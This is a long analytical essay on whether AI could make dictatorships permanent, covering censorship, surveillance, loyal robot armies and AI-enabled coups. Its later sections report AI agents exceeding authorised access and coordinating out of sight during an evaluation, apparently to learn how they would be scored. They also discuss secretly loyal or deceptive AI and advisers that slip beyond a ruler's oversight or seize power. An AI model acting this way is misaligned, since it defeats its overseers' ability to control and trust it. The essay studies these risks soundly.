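In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might turn the concentration of information from the great handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships into a decisive advantage. The political scientist Henry Farrell disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He says dictatorships have always struggled to collect honest data, and that AI trained on dishonest data will make mistakes.

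Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested this idea on censorship. He argues that autocrats face a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The more harshly a government punishes dissent, the less people express it, which leaves an AI system fewer examples to learn from.

Yang used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. To approximate how real censors train AI, he scored the posts with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when a regime most needs its censors. During these crises, people began to express views they had been hiding (Kuran described this hiding as preference falsification).

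Farrell reports that in Yang's simulations, training the AI on more posts from the censored network barely improved it, because the new posts had the same gaps as the old ones. Adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers helped significantly, because they contained the kind of language that people avoided on the censored network.

Other evidence supports the first step of Yang's argument, that repression changes the data. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users, and 90.4% admitted to some self-censorship. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software separately on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions learned very different associations for words such as "democracy" and "freedom".

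A commenter on Farrell's post objects that China's regime has lasted since 1949 without good data on what people think. It has relied on reports from local officials and on informants who listen to their neighbours. This is a fair reply to the claim that bad data will bring the regime down, but Yang found only that repression makes one tool less useful. A less accurate censor can still delete many posts.

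Censorship can also extend quickly to a new subject. In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a man who joked about it to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message stayed on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and his colleague never received it.

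The systems have also changed since Yang's experiment. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how China now uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to automate censorship. Training a model on text from around the world includes what Chinese people write when they can write freely, which gives the model some of the advantage that Yang's system gained from Twitter. But Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data aren't enough to solve the problem.

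He is probably right about systems that only recognise patterns they have seen before. Law likewise writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read", and gives the example of Chinese protesters who held up blank sheets of paper. But a human censor who had never seen such a protest could work out what the blank paper meant, and so could a human-level AI. The case for permanent rule assumes AI at least that capable.

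*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that data from democracies are valuable to AI that governments use for repression. This would be more of a problem for a world government, because no free country would be left to supply the data. The government could keep old records, but they would become less useful each year for learning what people were currently angry about. It would then have to depend on watching what people did in private.

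### The calibration dilemma

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction creates a problem for autocrats that better AI can't remove. A system that looks for future troublemakers estimates how risky each person is, but someone must decide how much risk justifies action. A low threshold leads the police to go after many harmless people (false positives), who then have a reason to hate the regime, while a high threshold lets real opponents escape (false negatives). They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

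Their example is a population of a million people that includes ten real threats. A system that is 99% accurate would catch about ten of them, but it would also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. If $b$ is the share of people who are threats, $s$ the share of threats that the system catches and $f$ the share of harmless people it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

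$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

With $b=0.00001$, $s=0.99$ and $f=0.01$, the answer is about one in a thousand.

The next table shows what happens as the government raises its threshold. It assumes that the AI gives everyone a risk score, and that the scores of harmless people and of threats each follow a bell curve. In the middle column, the curves are just far enough apart for the first row to match the example. In the right-hand column, better AI makes them one and a half times as far apart.

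| Harmless people flagged | Threats missed, out of ten | Threats missed with better AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | under 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.8 | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.13 |

With the first system, a government that flagged only ten harmless people would miss about a third of the threats. With the better system, it could catch nearly every threat while flagging only one harmless person. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI "can only shift" the trade-off, but it could shift it so far that the trade-off would hardly matter.

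They also write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events", but a government can change it by using the extra power to check flagged people again. Doctors do this when a screening test for a rare disease comes back positive. Suppose the government runs a second test, also 99% accurate, on only the people the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will clear 99% of the innocent people and leave about 100 flagged. A third independent test would leave about one. In the right-hand column, a tenth of the errors come from something that misleads every test, such as an innocent hobby that looks like bomb-making.

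| Tests | Threats still flagged, out of ten | Innocent people, independent errors | Innocent people, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 1,000 |

So the rarity of threats isn't enough to make the dilemma permanent. It persists only if something limits what the government can learn from further tests, such as errors that the tests share. For example, a journalist who interviews dissidents will look suspicious in her phone records, travel and list of friends. Testing her again on similar data won't clear her, although an investigator who read her articles might.

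People can also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, which Anastasopoulos and Lian treat as a case of Goodhart's observation. Plotters have the most reason to find out, so accuracy would probably fall most for the people the system is meant to catch, and a test that was 99% accurate last year may catch far fewer of them this year.

A third limit of the example is its fixed group of "real threats". Most people who join an uprising aren't plotting anything a month earlier, and the AI can't detect an intention that doesn't yet exist. Scanning everyone daily could catch the intention soon after it formed, but if a 99% accurate scan made new, independent errors each day, it would flag 97% of harmless people at least once a year. To avoid acting on false alarms, the government would have to wait for repeated warnings about the same person, which would give a fast-moving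 crowd more time.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the government does next. Arresting 10,000 innocent people in a city of a million would cause outrage, but if the government only watched them more closely, they might never notice. Assigning each of them a human-level AI watcher for a month would cost $45 million, or $45 per inhabitant, at the lowest of the rough rates estimated earlier, about $54,000 a year per watcher.

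Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe how officials distort the data. If Beijing demands stability, local officials may hide unrest, and if it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats to seem diligent. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how well they work. Beijing has tried to keep control of the technology by requiring major platforms, since March 2022, to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a national registry. An AI adviser that depended on reports from human officials would still receive distorted information. This problem would be much smaller in an automated state whose AI systems were loyal and had no careers to protect.

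### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a colour-coded health status on their phones. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a report from March 2020 that errors in phone-location data had sent people into quarantine. People often got no clear explanation and had no practical way to appeal.

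In 2022 a corruption scandal caused a run on rural banks in Henan province. Depositors planned to travel there to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red to stop them. This worked at first, which shows how easily a government can repurpose a system. But depositors still demonstrated in July, and the protest ended in violence. The tactic also showed the public that officials could use the codes against anyone.

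That October, banners on the Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacked the surveillance state and called for action against the "dictator". In late November, a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them, and protests broke out in several cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo article *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the movement had been growing for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance.

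On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of Covid restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such reversals "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until the public reacts, then suddenly loosen it and use propaganda to repair the damage.

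The protests show that a government with some of the world's most extensive surveillance can still be surprised by its people. They are weaker evidence about the calibration dilemma, because the health codes were meant to identify people who might carry a virus, not future dissidents, and three years of lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been the main reason for the change of policy.

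The outcome is also consistent with successful feedback control. The government noticed serious unrest, gave up the policy that had caused it within about two weeks, and punished some of the people involved. Its forecast had failed, but it kept power. A regime can do this repeatedly if it can meet the public's demands without endangering its power. Some protesters had also made political demands, and the government conceded none of those.

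### Iran's cameras and the uprising of 2026

Large protests began in Iran in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom police had detained over her headscarf, died in custody. The state responded by using AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to appear in public without the required covering.

False alarms don't explain this failure. A camera can tell fairly easily whether a woman's hair is covered, and if the system also identifies her correctly, the alarm is correct. But when very large numbers of women openly break the rule, the state has to punish them all or show that it can't. Better recognition doesn't help much with that, but automatic penalties might, for example if software could fine every woman it identified or cut off her bank account without involving an official.

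Iran's cameras did not prevent a far larger uprising in January 2026, when millions protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since 1979. They write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". That figure is an unconfirmed, possible upper range, and estimates made so soon after a massacre are often unreliable. Even a tenth of that toll would mean that the state had resorted to killing on a large scale.

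Iran is therefore poor evidence that AI keeps regimes in power or that its limits bring them down. The cameras may have helped police find some protesters afterwards, and no one can say how many people would have marched without them. The willingness of enough armed men to shoot decided the outcome in January. An automated army would remove a government's uncertainty about whether its forces will shoot, which more accurate cameras would not do.

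### Ways of avoiding surveillance

Opponents of surveillance have mostly used cheap methods. Demonstrators in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks and pointed lasers at the lenses. Activists in Russia painted their faces in patterns meant to confuse facial recognition. Chinese internet users replace forbidden words with others that sound the same. People who expect the police to track their phones leave the phones at home.

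Methods of evading surveillance work best against a system that looks at one kind of data. A mask defeats a camera that needs to see a face, but the police may still recognise the wearer's walk, or trace him back to the street where he took the mask off. Leaving a phone at home hides someone's location, but looks suspicious if he normally carries it everywhere. AI that combined many kinds of data would make each method less useful, though its designers would still have to anticipate methods that nobody had yet tried.

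Evasion also makes it harder to organise. A pun obscure enough to escape the censor may also confuse the people it is meant to recruit. Moving from public posts to private chats protects a group but stops strangers from finding it. In Granovetter's model, people join a revolt once they see enough others join. If dissidents can't see one another, a revolt that spreads this way may stop after the first few people.

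Law advises Chinese people who use foreign platforms to write plainly and avoid the coded language common at home, so that censors can't collect examples of it to train their AI. This could slow down a system that learns from examples, but it would do little against one that could interpret coded language without them.

Citizens can use AI too. A dissident could ask a chatbot for uncensored news or for advice on avoiding surveillance. Truex reports in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* that some people expect tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to weaken dictatorships because they are difficult to censor. But a government that controls the internet can block foreign chatbots and require domestic ones to follow its rules. China already requires companies that offer generative AI to carry out identity checks and control content, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

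### Protests that never start

Surveillance works best for a regime when it stops protests before they start. If people stay at home because they expect a camera to identify them, journalists have no protest to report and researchers have none to count. Suppose people in a country would have held 100 protests in a year, and fear of surveillance prevents 90 of them. The other ten will be those whose participants were angriest or best at hiding. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that surveillance doesn't work.

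This bias affects the cases from China and Iran, which are well known because so many people protested. It affects *AI-tocracy* less, because *AI-tocracy* also counts the quarters in which a prefecture had little or no unrest. Its result is therefore better evidence about deterrence than any single uprising, although it concerns local protests and not attempts to overthrow the government.

In 2019, Russian police identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a one-man demonstration, using the Moscow metro's surveillance system. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia no longer recognised the court by the time it ruled, in 2023, that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates the right to privacy.

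Police who already have someone's picture can use cameras to find him. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at this, but they think it is far less reliable at picking out dangerous people from millions of citizens whom nobody suspects. Finding known people may still be enough to prevent many protests. If everyone who demonstrates alone can expect a visit from the police, few people will want to be the first in a crowd. Russia has also imprisoned opposition leaders, closed independent media and driven many critics abroad, so we can't tell from the small number of protests there how much the cameras contributed.

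People may also believe AI surveillance is more capable than it is, and fear it accordingly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never knew whether a guard was watching. A government that persuades people its AI sees everything can avoid watching most of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, as many Chinese people did when officials misused the health codes. They advise democratic governments and activists to publicise such failures.

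That advice makes sense for the systems of 2026, which miss a great deal. It would be dangerous under a system that could follow everyone, because the people who tested it would be arrested and their arrests would frighten others.

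## Who carries out the orders, and who else has AI

A camera can show the police whom to arrest, but somebody still has to make the arrest. In political scientists' models of dictatorship, a ruler's security depends mainly on whose cooperation he needs and how strong his opponents are, and less on his own cleverness. AI could change both of these main factors.

### Fear, information and the palace guard

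The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him anything unwelcome. Frightened ministers applaud as hard as loyal ones, so he can't tell how much support he has. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore buy support as well as punishing dissent, and tend to overpay because they don't know how much loyalty they already have.

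This is preference falsification from the ruler's point of view. AI surveillance could reduce it among both officials and citizens, at least until they learned what the system records.

A ruler also needs armed men, and a force strong enough to protect him is strong enough to depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers have tried to escape it by setting rival forces to watch each other, hiring foreigners with no local allies, and promoting less capable generals, who would be worse at organising a coup. But Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that governments promoting such generals make poor decisions and cope badly with crises.

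A simple model shows what more loyal soldiers would be worth. Suppose an army of strength $m$ leaves a yearly risk of $a/m$ that a revolt succeeds, and adds a yearly risk of $bm$ that the army itself takes over. The regime's hazard rate is then

$$h=\frac{a}{m}+bm.$$

It is lowest when $m=\sqrt{a/b}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. The table keeps $a$ at 1% and makes the army more loyal by lowering $b$.

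| Coup risk per unit of army strength ($b$) | Safest army strength | Total yearly risk | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2% | about 35 years |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.2% | about 350 years |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 0.02% | about 3,500 years |

An army a hundred times more loyal makes the regime only ten times safer, and only if the ruler also makes the army ten times stronger. If he kept the army at its old strength, the risk of revolt would stay at 1% a year. The model is crude. It ignores what armies cost and treats revolts and coups as separate. In practice, many revolts succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, so greater loyalty would probably lower $a$ as well.

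### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers to see dissent, but that they still need people to coerce the dissenters, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title borrows the delivery industry's term for the final stretch from the depot to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive part of the journey.

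Better surveillance can even give the police more work. Suppose 20,000 people march through a city whose police can make 500 arrests a day. If the police can identify only 300 marchers, they can arrest them all by evening. If facial recognition identifies all 20,000, the arrests will take 40 days, and many officers will find a neighbour or a cousin on their list. The government can choose to arrest only the leaders, but then it has little immediate use for most of the names.

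A ruler can respond by using AI surveillance on his own officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians couldn't fully observe what they thought or did. AI tools can now combine records once kept in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

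China has tried something similar against corruption. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky. In 2019 local governments began to withdraw it under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who still had enough influence to get rid of it.

Monitoring works best when disloyalty is rare. A government that discovers one wavering colonel can send another to arrest him. If half the army refuses an order, the ruler may have nobody to arrest the mutineers, even if he knows all their names. When soldiers stopped obeying Ceauşescu in December 1989, a complete list of them would have helped him little.

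### Loyal machines in place of soldiers and officials

Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that constraint. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job.

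The paper describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In the United States in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. A leader with enough loyal machines would not have to ask officials or soldiers. After taking power, he could also replace the people who had helped him, including his closest allies, and use AI workers to defeat strikes.

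Most of *AI-Enabled Coups* is about seizing power, but its argument applies at least as well to keeping power and is also the best answer to Lian. The last-mile problem exists because humans enforce the orders, and an obedient machine would enforce an order as readily as it would pass on a report.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also separates advice from enforcement. In a January 2026 essay he lists four tools of oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main worry about weapons and strategic AI is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A virtual Bismarck alone would still need a separate force to carry out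 its plans, as Bismarck needed Prussian soldiers.

Automated enforcement therefore needs much more than intelligence. The government must have machines that can search a house or hold a street, factories, fuel and spare parts to keep them working, and communications secure from anyone who might send false orders. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A force of 250,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $39 billion a year at $18 an hour, or about $2.2 billion at $1. The robots would work as many hours as 1.2 million human officers, enough for a very heavily policed country of 50 million people. But no robot at either price can yet do everything a police officer does.

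Some governments have announced plans to automate office work. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates wants autonomous agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. These plans concern clerks rather than soldiers, and nobody knows yet whether either government can carry them out.

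Advice from AI might still help a ruler get machines that carry out his orders. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state could ask an AI adviser how to persuade the country to accept loyal military AI, and whether those systems would really support him in a coup. A regime that starts with an AI adviser could in this way go on to automate the state.

Replacing soldiers with robots would be dangerous for the ruler. Generals who see the first robot battalions arrive know they are losing the power to remove him, and they may act while they can. He might reassure them with money or automate slowly enough that no single step seems worth a coup. He might also deploy the first robots near the palace. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening, so a fairly small robot force in the capital might be enough to defeat one.

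### A state that doesn't need its people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument about soldiers to everyone else in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They start from the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their people. Most governments have a selfish reason to pay for schools, hospitals and roads, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could collect its revenue from data centres and automated factories, and it would lose much of its reason to invest in its people or bargain with them.

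Around half of world output now goes to pay for human labour, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues use. If every worker went on strike, a government that taxes all income at the same rate would lose about half its revenue directly, and far more in practice because most machines need people to run them. If labour's share fell to 2% and the machines ran themselves, the same strike would cost the government 2% of its revenue, a loss that a ruler could ignore for years.

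*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article from Georgetown University, likewise predicts that replacing human labour will concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist. People without wages can't easily fund an opposition newspaper or support the families of prisoners.

Outcomes vary among oil states. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them generous benefits, partly to keep them content. A ruler with a loyal machine army would have less need to keep his citizens content, but if machines had also made the country a hundred times richer, he could give everyone a comfortable life for a small share of its output. Comfortable people may have less reason to revolt, so the regime might be very stable without being especially cruel.

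The strongest form of the argument is that people lose leverage over a state when it no longer needs their labour. People who are useful to a state can punish it by refusing to work, and rulers have often made concessions to avoid this. Without that threat, people's welfare depends on what the ruler wants. If the ruler didn't own the chips and power stations, whoever did would gain the leverage that workers had lost.

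### Whether the machines would obey

Nobody has shown that AI enforcers would be loyal to a dictator. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there would be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms as well. They worry more about ambiguity over whom or what the systems should obey. In one of their scenarios, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots follow some of his illegal orders.

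Today's AI models offer only weak resistance to authoritarian requests. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested leading models and found that some refused direct requests, but all of them complied when the request was hidden in code. A government could similarly hide an unlawful order by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks. Human soldiers can be fooled this way too, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to be easier to fool, because it has less information about its situation and its owners can train it on false information about recent events.

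An AI that is willing to help a dictator may still not obey reliably, and some AI agents in 2026 were not reliably obedient. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

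These incidents are evidence that developers can't yet guarantee obedience, even from systems they built themselves. They are weaker evidence about the systems a regime might use decades from now, when engineers may have better methods. The agents also went beyond their instructions while pursuing an assigned task, not while trying to overthrow anybody. That behavior could still be disastrous in a police force. An agent judged by the number of protests might hide protests from the government, or seize a telephone network to prevent them.

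OpenAI could hold back a model it didn't trust, but a government that had replaced its human police with machines would find that much harder, because switching them off would leave the country without police. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports a warning from Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI.

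A flaw shared by every copy limits what voting can achieve, and it would also make a machine army fail differently from a human one. If each of an army's 100 units independently had a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about ten would refuse on average, and the chance of more than 30 refusing would be below one in a hundred million. If the units were instead identical machines with a 1% chance of all refusing together, each would be ten times less likely to refuse, but the ruler would have a 1% chance of losing the entire army at once. Human soldiers watch and copy one another, so their army can collapse quickly too, but it usually takes hours or days, and some units stay loyal.

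The machines might also be loyal to somebody else. Davidson and colleagues describe "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for whoever trained it. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. More advanced AI could hide its goals much better. If the systems that design the next generation of AI are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, he could have them pass that loyalty on until it reaches the army's AI. Auditors might miss it if their own AI were weaker than the company's.

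Gunitsky thinks rulers will face this danger even without elaborate sabotage. In an article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, he calls the engineers who maintain a regime's AI "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and eventually auctioned the throne. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and what the ruler sees. If they sided with a challenger, they could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail on the right day, and the ruler might never know why. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes.

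A small group of engineers is still easier to watch and to pay than an army, and the engineers have no soldiers unless they can command the machines. The greater danger to a ruler may be that a few engineers ally with a rival who can use the access they give him. AI that maintained and retrained itself would end the ruler's dependence on engineers, but then no human would understand the system well enough to warn him if it changed.

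### The ruler who can't check his adviser

A ruler can ordinarily question an adviser, ask for a second opinion and dismiss the adviser if things go badly. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such controls depend on the minds on each side being roughly similar. If an AI adviser is vastly more capable than the ruler, it understands him much better than he understands it, and he can no longer monitor it properly. Rost writes mainly about citizens governed by AI, but a dictator with a superintelligent adviser would be in much the same position.

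Rost also finds that safeguards which normally work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee the system. A ruler might plan to audit his AI adviser, compare it with another and shut it down if necessary, but he needs to understand the audit to act on it and to recognise a betrayal before he will shut the adviser down.

The ruler could judge the adviser by its results instead. If it predicts that a bridge will stand and the bridge stands, he doesn't need to understand the engineering. Political advice is harder to judge because he never sees what would have happened if he had ignored it. If the adviser recommended arresting a popular general and no coup followed, it could cite that as proof that it was right.

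Even a poor chance of catching each betrayal could protect the ruler if the adviser had to betray him often. If he detects each disloyal act independently with probability $d$, he misses all $k$ acts with probability $(1-d)^k$. An adviser would get away with 20 disloyal acts about 12% of the time if each had a 10% chance of detection, and about 82% of the time if each had a 1% chance. A much more intelligent adviser might drive $d$ close to zero, or might need only one disloyal act.

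Niu (2026) describes a slower way for a ruler to lose control, called "chancellorization" after the chief ministers of imperial China. The ruler keeps formal authority, but the capacity to govern passes to whoever prepares his decisions. Failures also become less visible, even if they are just as common. The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the chancellor's post in 1380 because he feared a rival, but later emperors came to rely on secretaries, who gained a great deal of power without the chancellor's title by reading officials' papers and drafting the emperors' replies.

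An AI adviser could take power from a ruler without rebelling. The ruler might approve 99% of its proposals because they are good, and gradually forget how to judge the rest. Japan's emperors kept their throne throughout the Tokugawa period while the shoguns governed. A dictator could similarly remain ruler in name long after an AI had begun to make the decisions. If the AI didn't share his goals, its rule would become permanent instead of his.

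A ruler who used AI to take power would be especially vulnerable to it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI with the means to seize power, and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed until the AI took power for itself.

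The usual remedy would be to rely on AI of roughly human level, which the ruler and a few trusted people could test and supervise using the methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. But the ruler would then lose the superhuman advice. Gunitsky presents AI as a way an autocrat might avoid having to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser would face that choice again, because the more capable the adviser was, the less he could check its loyalty. An automated state staffed with human-level AI would have less of this problem, which is another reason to think it could last longer than a ruler who depends on one superintelligent adviser.

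### Opponents with slightly weaker AI

Dissidents and rival states can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI gives autocrats advantages in scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. The outcome of a contest between a ruler and these opponents depends on how much better the ruler's AI is than theirs.

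Suppose $I$ is the ratio of the government's AI capability to its opponents', and $R$ is the ratio of everything else that helps to win, such as weapons, money and police. A common way to model a contest gives the government a chance of winning of

$$P=\frac{R\,I^{\alpha}}{R\,I^{\alpha}+1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling AI capability is worth as much as doubling everything else. A smaller $\alpha$ means diminishing returns to intelligence.

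| Returns to intelligence ($\alpha$) | AI ten times better, other resources equal | AI ten times better, 100 times the resources | AI ten times worse, 100 times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

The figures only illustrate the logic, because nobody can measure intelligence on a scale where "ten times better" has an exact meaning. When the two sides are otherwise equal and diminishing returns are steep, a tenfold lead in AI gives only slightly better than even odds of winning. This is a good argument that a government can't rely on better AI alone to keep power. But an established dictatorship usually has far more weapons and money than its opponents. Diminishing returns then help the dictatorship, even if the rebels have better AI, as the right-hand column shows.

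The small differences in the middle column still affect how long a regime lasts. With one such contest every ten years, its half-life would be about 6,900 years if it had a 99.9% chance of surviving each contest, and about 880 years if it had a 99.2% chance. Diminishing returns could therefore greatly shorten a regime's rule even if it remained very likely to survive any one contest.

The gap between the best AI and the AI an opposition could get is fairly small in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models for free. Opponents of a government with the best American AI could therefore use models roughly half a year behind it, if they had the hardware.

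A lag of half a year matters more the faster AI improves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that pace, a lag of six and a half months would equal about five years of progress at recent rates. Developers might also stop releasing their best systems. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public for a long time.

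Opponents catch up with any fixed level of AI ability. The computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, so matching today's system in two years would take about a ninth as much. An opposition that only needs AI good enough to translate banned news or check official claims will probably get it, but one that has to match the government's newest cyberweapons may always be too late.

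### Chips, foreign suppliers and the rest of the world

A downloaded model is of little use without chips to run it on. A government that controlled all the large data centres in its country could run far more copies of an AI than its opponents, even if theirs was equally intelligent. Davidson and colleagues use a projection in which the largest AI company has the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030. If a human-level system needed $10^{15}$ operations a second, the middle of the range they consider, the company could run about 80 million copies, while a dissident group with ten hidden H100s could run about eight.

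Eight copies could still do useful work, such as writing leaflets or finding a weakness in a police database, and a single serious weakness might be enough. But they couldn't follow everything 80 million copies were doing. A government could also require a licence for every powerful chip, though smaller and more efficient models would make this rule harder to enforce over time.

Few dictators control the hardware they need. Gunitsky notes that most autocracies can't build the best AI and will have to rent it from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the giant data centre central to the UAE's plans. A regime whose police relied on rented AI could suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted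 the controls on 30 June.

Gunitsky compares this with the old practice of hiring foreign guards. Byzantine emperors used the Varangian Guard because its men had no local faction to join. Foreign AI might reduce the risk of a palace coup in the same way. Unlike the Varangians, however, an American company answers to a powerful foreign government.

China can build advanced models, but it has only about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours argues that it couldn't keep up without American help. Chinese companies' success is therefore limited evidence that a rival could catch up with a regime that controlled the chips and kept its research secret.

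Foreign rivals could also help the opposition. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside and to provide information channels that those governments can't block. A dictator who had disarmed every opponent at home could still face dissidents using a superpower's AI. As long as such rivals exist, he needs to match them as well as control his own people.

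He would escape this only if his country came to dominate the others. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading country might do this by stopping rivals from building advanced AI, by developing weapons as important as nuclear ones, or by growing much faster than everyone else. If a country with a quarter of world output grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years. Starting from 1%, it would take about 29 years.

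During those years the other countries could copy its technology, cut off its supplies or attack it before the gap became too wide. They would be most likely to act if they saw the danger early and agreed on a response. A large country that was already ahead in AI would give them the least time, which makes a dictatorship there far more dangerous than one in a small state that rents its AI. If the country did outgrow all the others, no foreign army could remove its government and no outside supplier could switch off its AI.
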